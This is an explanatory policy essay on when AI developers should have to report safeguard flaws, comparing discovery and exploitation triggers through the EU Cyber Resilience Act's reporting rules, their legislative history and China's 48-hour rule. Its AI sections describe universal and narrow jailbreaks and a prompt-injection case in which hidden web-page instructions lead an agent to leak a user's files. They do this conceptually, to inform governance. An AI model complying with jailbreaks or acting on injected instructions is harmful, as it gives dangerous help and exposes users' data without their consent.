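# When a duty to report flaws in AI models should begin: at discovery or at exploitation

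## What is a reporting trigger, and what is a flaw in an AI model's safeguards?

A reporting trigger is the event that starts a legal duty to report. Where reporting is mandatory, that event is usually a serious accident. For example, American hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, and airlines must report certain collisions to the aviation regulator. Both examples come from *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which compares nine safety-critical industries.

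Lawmakers have only begun to settle what should trigger a duty to report for companies that develop AI models. The difficult question is whether a developer must tell a public authority about a weakness that has not yet hurt anyone. Suppose an outside tester finds a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to help with a wide range of dangerous requests it would normally refuse. The tester tells the developer privately, and the developer confirms that the method works, but nobody knows of any misuse.

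Under a discovery trigger, a developer must report a flaw once it learns that the flaw exists, while under an exploitation trigger it must report only once there is evidence that someone has used the flaw maliciously. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers connected hardware and software, has an exploitation trigger. Manufacturers must notify authorities of a vulnerability once there is reliable evidence of malicious use, according to the text in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*. It is hard to discuss whether the same rule would suit AI models without defining terms carefully, because safety engineers, security researchers and legislators use some of the same words for different things.

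### Flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines terms for an online form through which anyone can report a problem with an AI system. Its broadest term is flaw, which means any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a written or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A flaw need not involve bad intent or have hurt anyone yet. The paper defines hazard and vulnerability identically, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, because safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second for the same thing.

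The glossary in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) also treats "hazard" and "vulnerability" as equivalent. Wei and Heim distinguish them because in cybersecurity a vulnerability is something an outsider can exploit, whereas an AI system can do harm without an attacker. The distinction is worth keeping. For example, a chatbot that gets drug doses wrong has a hazard, while one that a determined user can talk into helping with a nerve agent has both a hazard and a vulnerability.

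Longpre and colleagues do not define "exploit", which can mean two things. As a noun, it means the method or code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and as a verb, it means using that method on a real target. A tester who produces a working jailbreak has therefore produced an exploit without exploiting anything in the sense that matters for an exploitation trigger. Security professionals call the tester's demonstration a proof of concept.

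A near miss is an event that did no harm but could have done so in other circumstances. Wei and Heim give the example of a model that makes a political deepfake, which social media platforms remove before it spreads. Near misses far outnumber accidents in some fields that count them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. The tester's jailbreak revealed a hazard, but nothing went wrong outside the test. Because the tester planned it, the jailbreak is not a near miss under the STPA glossary's definition, which covers only unplanned events.

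Laws tend to use the word "incident", the term on which people agree least. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public archive, also accepts near harm. Longpre and colleagues require only a real-world policy violation, which seems to include every case in which a user extracts a forbidden answer, even if the user never acts on it. The threshold is lower still in cybersecurity, where *Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition covering any occurrence that "actually or potentially" endangers a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A statute that simply told developers to report incidents would therefore have a different trigger under each definition. Sidhu and colleagues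 list the boundary between incident and near miss among the field's open problems.

Wei and Heim distinguish more cleanly between conditions and events. A hazard is a condition, and it becomes a "situation" when the system enters an environment where it could do harm, for instance when a developer releases the model to the public. Events include near misses and harm events. Developers and testers find conditions by looking for them, through evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a system to expose its weaknesses). People learn of events only after the system is in use, through monitoring, complaints or news reports. A discovery trigger therefore depends on testing, while an exploitation trigger depends on somebody noticing what users do.

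### Safeguards, jailbreaks and universality

Safeguards are the measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers use several layers of them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists four in its draft framework for grading jailbreaks: training the model to behave safely, classifiers, access controls, and offline monitoring, which means reviewing use after the fact. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks the conversation and blocks requests or answers that look harmful.

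A jailbreak is an input or method that gets past some or all of these defences, though what it unblocks is not always dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, so that if they slightly misjudge a request, it is still unlikely to be harmful. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests within this safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them.

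Developers do not expect to eliminate jailbreaks. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to them. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that this is because a model learns from examples when to answer and when to refuse, and no set of examples teaches the distinction perfectly. A duty to report every jailbreak would therefore cover much routine testing, so proposals tend to focus on universal or severe jailbreaks.

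"Universal" also has several meanings. For CNAS, a jailbreak is universal if the same added text works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. Anthropic's examples concern many tasks within one field, cyberattack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set the most concrete test, offering $25,000 for a single prompt that would get all five of its biology safety questions answered from a fresh chat without setting off moderation. A prompt could pass that test and be useless for hacking. Longpre and colleagues use "universal flaws" to mean flaws that affect many developers' systems at once. This is a separate property, because a jailbreak can work on every dangerous request to one model and fail on every other model. A law that used the word "universal" without specifying a test would invite argument over what it meant.

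A universal jailbreak is not necessarily severe, either. Scoring under Anthropic's draft framework starts with how much the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond tools already available. If it adds nothing, the score is zero, however broad the method. In one of the framework's hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a real security hole made public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before anyone else could find the hole, but the same behaviour scores zero today because every scanner detects it.

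### From suspicion to harm

A legislator could start the duty at any of at least seven points between the first rumour of a weakness and an injury to a person. Software security already has a rougher scale of this kind. The *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization Guide* from the US cybersecurity agency (CISA, 2022) sorts vulnerabilities by the evidence of exploitation: none, a public proof of concept, or active exploitation. CISA uses the scale to decide which repairs are most urgent, not to impose reporting duties.

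| Starting point | What the developer knows | Nearest value on CISA's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | Someone says the safeguards fail, and nobody has checked | None |
| Reproduced flaw | The developer's staff have repeated the failure | None |
| Confirmed severe flaw | Staff have established that the failure gives real help towards serious harm | None |
| Public circulation | Strangers can obtain the method | Public proof of concept |
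| Attempted misuse | Someone with apparent bad intent has tried the method | Active |
| Successful misuse | The model gave that person the help | Active |
| Harm | Someone has acted on the help, and others have suffered | Active |

The software scale treats the first three rows the same, although most of the argument about AI safeguards is about them. A rumour and a confirmed route to weapons advice both count as "none". The scale does clearly separate these rows from attempted misuse. CISA also keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reports that a failed attack, such as one on a decoy machine, is enough for an entry, but scanning, research and proof-of-concept code are not. By that standard, a tester's jailbreak counts as exploitation only once a criminal tries to use it, even if the attempt fails.

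The rows run from weaker to stronger evidence of danger, but events need not follow that order. A developer may first hear of a jailbreak from a public post or the police. *What is SSVC?*, a guide from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that exploitation status can change at any moment as new evidence arrives. CISA's value "none" means only that there is no evidence of exploitation. The agency has no option for "unknown" and tells analysts to choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events, which works better where there is a long record of attacks.

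The gap between the last two rows is wider for AI than for ordinary software. An intruder who exploits a security flaw in a company's server has usually wronged the company already, but a person who gets dangerous instructions out of a model may act on them months later, where the developer cannot see, or may never act on them.

### Authorities, users and the public

Arguments about early reporting often treat three acts as one: telling an authority, telling users, and publishing. Wei and Heim describe reporting as a formal, one-way message from one party to a body with oversight, and disclosure as a message from one party to many. The Cyber Resilience Act also gives manufacturers separate duties to notify the authorities and to inform affected users (Springlex, 2024). Neither duty requires them to publish the technical details.

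In the AI literature, "reporting" often means that an outside researcher tells the developer about a flaw. OpenAI (2026) runs a standing private programme that pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards, and participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. People will say a researcher "reported" a finding through that programme even if no government hears of it. Anthropic has promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks, but the company judges which ones are significant.

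Publishing a flaw, reporting it to an authority and telling users about it carry different risks. Publishing a jailbreak before the developer has a remedy gives it to attackers. A confidential report to an authority does so only if it leaks, but that danger is real, and Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unrepaired flaws would itself attract attackers. Telling users about a flaw in ordinary software lets the likely victims protect themselves by installing an update, but with a jailbreak the attacker is a user, and the potential victims may never have used the model. Because these risks differ, an objection to publishing early does not by itself count against reporting early to an authority.

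### Five test cases

The following cases differ in who knows about the flaw, who has used it and who can do anything about it.

In Case A, described at the beginning, an outside tester privately reports a universal jailbreak of a hosted model (one that runs on servers the developer controls), and there is no sign of misuse. Once the developer has reproduced the result, a discovery trigger applies but an exploitation trigger does not.

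In case B, someone posts the same jailbreak publicly. The flaw is no worse than before, but far more people can use it. Under Anthropic's draft framework, a technique gets the lowest score for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the full score once it is public. A developer may not know at first which case it faces. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that only Google and CERT/CC ask reporters whether they have made the flaw public or are about to.

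In Case C, the developer's logs show an account using the jailbreak to seek help with a weapon. If the user is malicious, this is at least attempted misuse. The logs may show what the model answered, but they are less likely to show whether the user is a would-be attacker, a novelist or a tester who did not identify themselves.

In Case D, someone defeats the safeguards of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer has no logs from copies on other people's machines, so evidence of misuse would have to come from elsewhere. The developer also cannot repair or recall those copies. A report might still warn others, but it could not lead to the kind of fix possible for a hosted model.

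In case E, hidden instructions in a web page make an AI agent (a model that can take actions, such as opening documents or browsing) leak files from a user's device. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is not quite a jailbreak, because the user asked for nothing forbidden. Wei and Heim describe safety measures as protecting outsiders from the AI system, and security measures as protecting the system from outsiders. Cases A to D are mainly about safety, while case E is about security. It involves an attacker, a device and an owner who never gave permission, and is the closest of the five to the software break-ins for which the EU wrote its rule.

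## What does the EU Cyber Resilience Act require, and when does its clock start?

The EU Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rule covers connected products, such as routers, laptops and baby monitors, and software that people install on their own devices. The Act covers remote servers only where a product needs the server to perform one of its functions, so a chatbot that people use only through a web browser would generally fall outside it. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

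### What counts as active exploitation?

Under Article 3(42), a vulnerability counts as actively exploited once reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor has used it in a system whose owner had not given permission.

The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) mention several sources of reliable evidence of exploitation, including a customer who reports a break-in, a security firm's published research, a government agency's warning, and telemetry, the technical data that products send back to their maker. Another example is a honeypot, a decoy machine that lures attackers. An attack on a decoy harms no customer, which suggests that exploitation need not have a victim. Recital 68 of the Act fits less easily with this reading, because it describes active exploitation as a security breach that affects users or other people. Recitals, which form the Act's preamble,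 help courts interpret the law but impose no duties of their own.

Because the reporting duty requires a malicious actor, it does not cover ordinary security research. Under Recital 68, flaws discovered without malice, "for purposes of good faith testing, investigation, correction or disclosure" to make a system's owner and users safer, "should not be subject to mandatory notification". The Commission gives two examples of zero-days, which are flaws that have no fix yet. Ethical hackers report one through a bug-bounty programme, under which a company pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, and a laboratory finds the other while testing the product for its manufacturer. The manufacturer need not report either flaw if there is no evidence that anyone has exploited it maliciously, but must do so if a criminal later uses it.

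The exploitation must also have happened in a system. Even a very serious vulnerability does not trigger reporting by itself, according to *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Attack code that anyone can download also seems not to trigger reporting until somebody uses it on a real system. A single past attack is probably enough, since the definition refers to an actor who "has exploited" the flaw. The Commission's guidance leaves a little doubt, because it refers to a vulnerability that "is being actively exploited".

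The permission that matters is that of the attacked system's owner, who is usually a customer and not the manufacturer. People hired by a bank to break into its own network have permission, even though they use the same methods as criminals. Even a criminal who practises on a router he bought has the owner's permission, so his experiments would not count.

The Act separately defines a broader category, the exploitable vulnerability. Under Article 3(41), a flaw qualifies if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions", whether or not anyone has done so. The European Commission's *CRA draft guidance* of March 2026 explains that some flaws do not qualify because they work only in theory, for instance in a laboratory or a simulation. A researcher who breaks into a normally configured router has probably shown that its flaw is exploitable. The flaw becomes an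 actively exploited vulnerability only when an attacker uses it to break into somebody else's router.

### When does a manufacturer become aware?

The reporting deadlines run from the moment the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation. Section 9.1 of the Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026 explains what this means. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final version, a manufacturer is aware once an initial assessment has given it "a reasonable degree of certainty" that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product. The March draft of the guidance had the same test.

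The draft also describes how a manufacturer becomes aware of a flaw being exploited. The manufacturer may notice something suspicious itself, or a customer, an authority or a journalist may alert it. It should then immediately assess whether the product has the flaw and whether an attacker is using it. The answer may be clear from the outset or take a while to establish. The draft emphasises prompt action but sets no maximum number of hours for the assessment, so a slow investigation could delay the start of the clock.

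Orrick notes that the Commission tied the meaning of "becoming aware" to existing EU rules on cybersecurity incidents and personal data breaches. A company may have to report one attack under several of these laws, and a shared idea of awareness makes that somewhat easier. Addleshaw Goddard points out that the thresholds, recipients and deadlines still differ.

The guidance is not binding, and accounts of its status conflict. Orrick gives 27 July as the date of adoption, but *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an independent guide from cyberresilienceact.eu, describes the text as approved, with formal adoption to follow once all the translations are ready. This may matter little in practice, because the national authorities that enforce the Act are likely to follow the Commission's reading.

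The European Commission lists ways a manufacturer might learn that a flaw is being exploited, such as monitoring its own products or reading criminal forums, but says the reporting duty does not require any of them. A company that collects little data from its products may therefore learn of attacks late, or not at all, without breaking the reporting rule. A credible tip from someone else should still prompt an assessment.

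The duty to report starts when a manufacturer learns that a flaw is being exploited, even if it already knew about the flaw. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a company need not report exploitation that it knew about before the rules change over on 11 September 2026. It must report exploitation that it learns of afterwards, even if it knew about the flaw before that date. The final guidance also confirms that the duty continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product.

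### One flaw from discovery to final report

Suppose a company in Ireland makes a home router and sells it in Ireland, France and Germany. The router has a flaw that lets an outsider log in without a password. The dates below are invented, but the deadlines come from the Act.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | Effect under the reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October | A researcher privately tells the company about the flaw | None |
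| 7 October | The company's engineers reproduce it | None |
| 19 October | Criminals begin breaking into customers' routers, but the company does not know | None |
| 2 November | An internet provider tells the company about strange traffic from the routers | The company should assess the report immediately |
| 3 November, 10:00 | Engineers trace the traffic to the flaw and are reasonably certain of an attack | The clock starts |
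| 4 November, 10:00 | 24 hours have passed | Deadline for the early warning |
| 6 November, 10:00 | 72 hours have passed | Deadline for the fuller notification |
| 20 November | The company releases an update that fixes the flaw | The 14 days for the final report begin |
| 4 December | 14 days have passed since the fix | Deadline for the final report |

The company knows about the flaw for 29 days before the clock starts, and criminals are using it for the last 15. If the law used a discovery trigger that required the company to reproduce the flaw first, the clock would start on 7 October, 12 days before the first attack.

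In the early warning, the company needs to state only that it is dealing with a reportable event and in which EU countries the product is available. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, in its publication *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, tells companies not to delay the warning for a deep technical analysis. The 72-hour notification describes the event, gives an initial assessment and lists the measures the company has taken or plans to take. The final report contains the full analysis of the cause and the details of the fix. The law firm Lewis Silkin quotes the final guidance as requiring companies to update their notifications "progressively" as their investigations advance.

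The final report is due within 14 days of a remedy becoming available, and the remedy does not have to be a complete fix. If the router company had published a workaround on 6 November, such as a setting that blocks the attack, its final report would have been due on 20 November. If it never found a fix or a workaround, the 14 days would never begin, but it would still have to submit the early warning and the 72-hour notification.

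### Who receives the reports, and what are users told?

The company files each report once, through an online platform run by ENISA. The report goes simultaneously to ENISA and to one national CSIRT, the coordinator. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that this CSIRT is normally in the country where the company mainly makes decisions about its products' cybersecurity. In the example this is Ireland, and the Irish team then passes the report to its counterparts in France and Germany. A company with no establishment in the EU must work through a list, starting with the country where its authorised representative handles the most products and ending with the country that has the most users. CSIRTs also share some information with market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act.

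Under Article 16(2), the coordinating CSIRT may delay passing a report to other countries in exceptional circumstances. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) describes these circumstances. If the information is too dangerous to spread, the CSIRT may wait until there is a security update or advice that users can follow. For example, if the vulnerable version of a program differs only slightly from a safe one, a report might contain enough for someone with little skill to build an attack. The CSIRT may also wait if the manufacturer expects to have a fix soon, or if the CSIRT is the intermediary in a coordinated disclosure and the parties have not yet agreed to publish.

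A CSIRT may also withhold a report because it has doubts about the recipient, for instance if one country's team has suffered a break-in or relies on outdated software. If attackers have compromised the reporting platform, the CSIRT should stop sharing through it until it is secure again. A delay must last no longer than strictly necessary, and the CSIRT must immediately tell ENISA about the delay, the reasons for it and when it intends to share the report.

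ENISA normally sees the whole report even when other countries have to wait. The exception is when a manufacturer declares in its 72-hour notification of a vulnerability that one of three special conditions in the Act applies. ENISA then learns only that the manufacturer has submitted a notification, what kind of product it concerns, the general nature of the exploit, and that the manufacturer has invoked security grounds. It receives the rest when the CSIRT releases it.

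The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users. If it does not inform them in time, the CSIRTs may do so themselves when this is proportionate and necessary to limit the damage. The European Commission said in its March draft that a manufacturer may limit the technical details to the customers concerned, particularly if they use its products in sensitive places where publication could help attackers. Once there is a fix, it may be appropriate to tell more people, partly so that users can check whether their products are still at risk.

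### Severe incidents

The Act also requires manufacturers to report severe incidents that affect a product's security. An incident is severe if it damages the product's ability to protect the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or if it introduces malicious code into the product or its users' systems. If an intruder broke into the router company's network and hid malicious code in the next software update, for example, the company would have to report it even if the router itself had no flaw.

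The early warning is due within 24 hours and the fuller notification within 72 hours, as for an exploited vulnerability. The final report is due one month after the 72-hour notification, whether or not the company has found a remedy.

An incident can be reportable even if it harms no customers. ENISA includes incidents that are only capable of weakening a product's protection, so the company might have to report the malicious update before any customer had installed it. The Commission's awareness test seems narrower, since it refers to an incident that has compromised the product's security. Both readings require an incident, and a researcher's private report of a flaw does not count as one.

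### Penalties and the platform's first months

A company that breaks the reporting rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is the Act's highest penalty tier, and the next tier's maximum is €10 million or 2%. Addleshaw Goddard suggests that authorities' power to order a product's withdrawal or ban its sale in the EU may matter more to companies.

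ENISA opened the platform on 11 September 2026, the day the reporting duty began. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, describes a fairly basic first version. It works only in English, and companies must type each notification into a web form because their own systems cannot send reports to it automatically. A company can file up to 20 notifications before the CSIRT has checked that its representative works for it.

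The first version could also make the deadlines hard to enforce. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the form does not record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, because ENISA has held that field back for a later release. An authority checking whether a company had met the 24-hour deadline would have to rely largely on the company's own records.

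ENISA must prepare a report on trends in the notifications every two years. The first is due by September 2028.

### What the Act requires at discovery

From 11 December 2027, the Act gives manufacturers duties when they discover a flaw, but telling the authorities is not one of them. Until then, the router company in the example must report any exploitation but has no duty under the Act to repair the flaw. Products already on the market before that date generally remain exempt from the repair duties unless someone substantially modifies them. The European Commission notes that a manufacturer may be unable even to investigate a flaw in an old product, because the staff who knew the code have left or the tools for building it no longer exist.

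For newer products, manufacturers must have procedures for handling and repairing vulnerabilities, whether their own staff or outsiders find them. They must also provide a policy on coordinated disclosure and a single contact point for reporting flaws. These duties last for the product's support period, which must be at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

Most products contain parts that others have made, including free software that volunteers maintain. Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in such a part must also report it to whoever makes or maintains the part, and must share any fix it has written. This duty begins at discovery, but the report goes to the people who can repair the part, not to a public authority.

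Under the final guidance, as summarised by Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer should report flaws through the component maker's own channels, particularly where disclosing a flaw before it is fixed could increase the risk. The manufacturer need not report the flaw if it can confirm that the component maker already knows, or if nobody maintains the component any more.

The same flaw can lead to different duties for different companies. Suppose two manufacturers use a free software component with a flaw that attackers are exploiting, but one of them has built its product so that the flawed code never runs. That company does not have to notify the authorities, because nobody can exploit the flaw in its product. It must still handle the flaw and tell the component's maintainer about it once those duties apply. The other company must notify the authorities if attackers have exploited the flaw in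 its product.

Manufacturers also must not launch a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Under the European Commission's March draft, a flaw counts as known if it appears in a prominent public database, reliable media have reported it prominently, a researcher has disclosed it privately, or the manufacturer's own tests have revealed it. A private report can therefore affect a launch even if no attacker knows about the flaw. The manufacturer has a limited time to confirm that the flaw is real and affects its product.

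The requirement is less strict than it sounds because it depends on the manufacturer's own assessment of the risk, including how severe the flaw is, how easily someone could exploit it and what damage it could do. If a tester finds a flaw shortly before launch, the manufacturer decides whether it can safely release the product or must repair it first. The requirement applies when the manufacturer places the product on the market, and the duty to handle vulnerabilities covers flaws found later.

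Reporting an unexploited flaw to the authorities is voluntary. Article 15 allows manufacturers and anyone else to notify them of vulnerabilities, threats, incidents and near misses. Addleshaw Goddard suggests that manufacturers consider a voluntary report when they are unsure how to classify an event. The platform could not yet accept voluntary reports in October 2026, and ENISA said only that it would add them in a future phase. Ireland's NCSC accepts urgent voluntary alerts about vulnerabilities and severe incidents by email, but only while the platform is officially offline.

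## Why did the EU choose exploitation and not discovery?

None of the EU's three lawmaking institutions proposed making manufacturers report every flaw they discovered. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a duty to report exploited flaws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, kept to that approach but disagreed about what counted as exploitation and who should receive the reports. The recitals on reporting explain why authorities need to hear about exploited flaws, but not why manufacturers may keep the others to themselves. Critics of the law came closer to giving a reason, because they thought that reporting even exploited flaws was dangerous.

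### From the 2022 proposal to the final text

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) gave manufacturers a single deadline. They had to notify ENISA within 24 hours of becoming aware of an actively exploited vulnerability, describing the flaw and anything they had done about it. ENISA would forward the report to the CSIRTs of the countries concerned, unless it had security grounds to withhold it, and would inform the market surveillance authorities.

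Recital 34 of the proposal says that CSIRTs need this information to do their work, and that it would help protect essential services and enforce the law. It also says that most connected products are sold throughout the EU, so an exploited flaw in any of them threatens the whole internal market. An unexploited flaw is just as widespread, so this last point gives little reason to prefer one trigger over the other. Exploitation does add urgency, because attackers are already using the flaw and may target other countries next.

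The proposal's definition of exploitation was narrower than the one in force today. It required reliable evidence that someone had run malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. An intruder who got into a router through a faulty login page and only copied files might have run no malicious code. The final definition covers a malicious actor exploiting the flaw by any means, and recital 68 of the final text gives weaknesses in a product's login functions as an example.

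The European Parliament (2023) kept the Commission's definition and ENISA as the recipient, but split the reporting into three steps. Companies would have 24 hours to send a short early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The final report would follow within a month of the notification or when a fix or workaround was available. Small and medium-sized companies would not have to send the early warning. Parliament also wanted anyone to be able to report other vulnerabilities voluntarily.

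Parliament's text gave importers a reporting duty that did not depend on exploitation. An importer that learned of a vulnerability had to tell the manufacturer, and if the product presented a "significant cybersecurity risk", it also had to tell the market surveillance authorities immediately. The text defined such a risk as one with a high likelihood of an incident that could do severe damage. Lawmakers were therefore willing to make some companies warn an authority about a danger before an attack, although the main reporting duty on manufacturers did depend on exploitation.

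The national governments proposed the widest trigger for reporting. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) counted a flaw as actively exploited if a malicious actor had attempted to exploit it, "irrespective of whether this attempt has been successful or not". A router's manufacturer would have had to report a flaw even if a firewall had stopped the criminals who tried to exploit it.

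The Council's text also introduced the category of exploitable vulnerability, which would have covered serious flaws before any attack. But the governments did not attach the reporting duty to this category, and they let manufacturers choose whether to report vulnerabilities "of which active exploitation has not yet been observed".

| | Commission, September 2022 | Parliament, July 2023 | Council, July 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
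|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the duty | Someone has run malicious code without the system owner's permission | Same as the Commission | A malicious actor has tried to exploit the flaw, even if the attempt failed | A malicious actor has exploited the flaw |
| First recipient | ENISA | ENISA | National CSIRT | National CSIRT and ENISA together |
| Deadlines | 24 hours | 24 hours, 72 hours and a final report | 24 hours and 72 hours | 24 hours, 72 hours and a final report |
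| Unexploited flaws | No duty | Voluntary reports | Voluntary reports | Voluntary reports |

People argued more in public about who should receive the reports than about when the duty to report should begin. The Record's *EU governments reject requiring manufacturers to report vulnerabilities to central cyber agency* describes how the governments refused to let reports go straight to ENISA. They wanted each manufacturer to tell the CSIRT in its own country, which would then warn the others through a shared platform. According to Agence Europe's *Cyber Resilience Act co-legislators seek balance between roles of ENISA and CSIRTs*, who should receive the reports was still a main point of dispute when negotiators were close to a deal.

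The negotiators reached a political agreement on 30 November 2023, and Parliament adopted its position on 12 March 2024 (Council of the European Union, 2024). They compromised on who should receive the reports, so each report goes to the national CSIRT and ENISA at the same time.

The definition no longer includes the Council's wording on failed attempts, and recital 68 refers only to actual breaches. One likely reason is that automated programs constantly try known attacks against every device they can reach, so a rule that counted failed attempts could have produced a great many reports about attacks that did nothing.

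### The objection to reporting unfixed flaws

In October 2023, while the institutions were still negotiating, a group of security experts asked them to drop or rewrite the reporting duty. They wrote to the responsible commissioner, Parliament's lead negotiator and the Spanish government, which then held the Council's presidency. The Washington think tank R Street published their letter as *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023). The digital-rights group EFF, which joined the letter, counted 56 experts, from organisations including Google, Panasonic and Trend Micro.

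They objected to reporting exploited flaws before a fix existed, not to a discovery trigger, which nobody had proposed. EDRi's *Make vulnerability disclosure in the Cyber Resilience Act more secure, not less* (2023), an open letter from that June, had already explained the problem. A manufacturer is unlikely to fix a flaw within a day of learning about an attack, so the reports would give dozens of government agencies a constantly updated list of unfixed flaws.

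The October signatories saw three dangers in such a collection. Intelligence services might use the flaws for spying, and the draft did nothing to stop them. Criminals or foreign governments might steal the reports. Even a report without full technical details could help them, because a skilled person who knows a flaw exists can often work out the rest. Manufacturers might also become less willing to hear from outside researchers if each finding triggered government notifications.

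The danger of theft had a well-known precedent in WannaCry, malicious software that hit 200,000 computers in 150 countries in 2017. The Commission's proposal cites WannaCry as a reason for the law. It spread with an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and then lost control of. The leak was not the only cause, since Microsoft had released a fix about two months before the outbreak, but the case shows how much damage a single exploit from a government's collection can do.

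The signatories' argument is weaker on the benefits of early reporting. They wrote that agencies could not use the information to protect anyone, but a CSIRT can help before there is a fix. It can tell network operators which traffic to block, advise customers to disconnect a device, or look for the same attack elsewhere. At least one attacker already knows about the flaw, so withholding it from the authorities does not keep it secret from everyone who might misuse it.

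They also described the deadline as 24 hours from exploitation, but the drafts counted the 24 hours from when the manufacturer became aware of it. A company that learned of an attack months after it began might already have a fix. The main worry still applied to any flaw that was unfixed when the report was due.

They preferred to delete the duty. Failing that, they wanted manufacturers to report only flaws they could mitigate, within 72 hours of a patch or other effective measure becoming public. In the router example, the first report would have been due on 23 November, about five weeks after the break-ins began, instead of 4 November. That would have protected the details of the flaw until customers could install the update, but the authorities could not have helped during the attack.

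ISPAB, a board that advises the US government on information security and privacy, also warned that early disclosure to ENISA and the member states could increase cybersecurity risk. A Commission official had briefed the board on 26 October 2023.

#### What changed, and what did not

One of the experts' requests was to exempt good-faith security research, and recital 68 of the final text does so.

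Lawmakers did not accept the proposal to wait for a fix, but they limited what manufacturers must hand over early and who can see it. The early warning no longer has to describe the vulnerability, as the Council had wanted. Article 16(5) of the final text requires ENISA to set up procedures so that information about a flaw with no fix or workaround goes only to people who need to know. The CSIRT's power to delay sharing and the limits, in exceptional cases, on what ENISA sees serve the same purpose.

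Some of these safeguards predate the October letter. Parliament's July text already limited the sharing of unfixed flaws to those with a need to know, and the Council's July text let a CSIRT delay passing on a report. Both texts came only a few weeks after EDRi's letter. The documents do not show how much either letter influenced the safeguards.

The request for a ban on offensive use failed. Parliament's text included a recital asking member states and ENISA to ensure that public bodies did not use reported vulnerabilities "for intelligence, surveillance or offensive purposes", but the reporting rules in Articles 14 to 17 of the final Act contain no such ban. They require confidentiality and secure handling, which should make theft less likely but do not stop an agency from misusing a report it received lawfully.

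The experts had also wanted the reporting article to refer to ISO/IEC 29147, an international standard for disclosing vulnerabilities, but Articles 14 to 17 do not mention it. The negotiators did not adopt the letter's broader suggestion either, which was that reporting should depend on factors such as a flaw's severity and the likelihood of wider exploitation. The duty to report therefore applies to a minor flaw once a single criminal has used it, but not to a severe and easily exploited flaw that no one has used yet.

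The same objections would apply more strongly to a discovery trigger. Authorities would hold reports of many more unfixed flaws, most of which no attacker was known to have. A leaked report of an unexploited flaw could reveal it to attackers for the first time, whereas a leaked report of an exploited flaw gives more attackers something that at least one already has.

### China's 48-hour rule

China's rules start the duty at discovery, even if no attack has happened. The *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, in force since 1 September 2021, require makers of network products to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The report must identify the product and version and describe the flaw's technical characteristics, danger and scope.

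The rules also generally bar people from publishing the flaw before the manufacturer has a fix, and they prohibit giving unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the manufacturer. A Chinese researcher can therefore tell an American company about a flaw in its own product, but cannot tell an independent team abroad. For a short period, the ministry may be one of very few bodies that know about the flaw.

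In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso used regulations, Chinese government websites and other public records to trace where the reports go. They found that the ministry shares reports with CNCERT/CC, China's national response team, which shares vulnerability information with partners. These include the Beijing bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. A university and a security company with past links to military hacking also receive information.

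Cary and Del Rosso showed that a manufacturer's report of a flaw can reach an intelligence service. They did not trace a particular flaw from a report to an attack, which would hardly be possible with public records because the reports are secret. Their study supports the European experts' fear that a defensive reporting system can supply offensive agencies, but it does not measure how often this happens.

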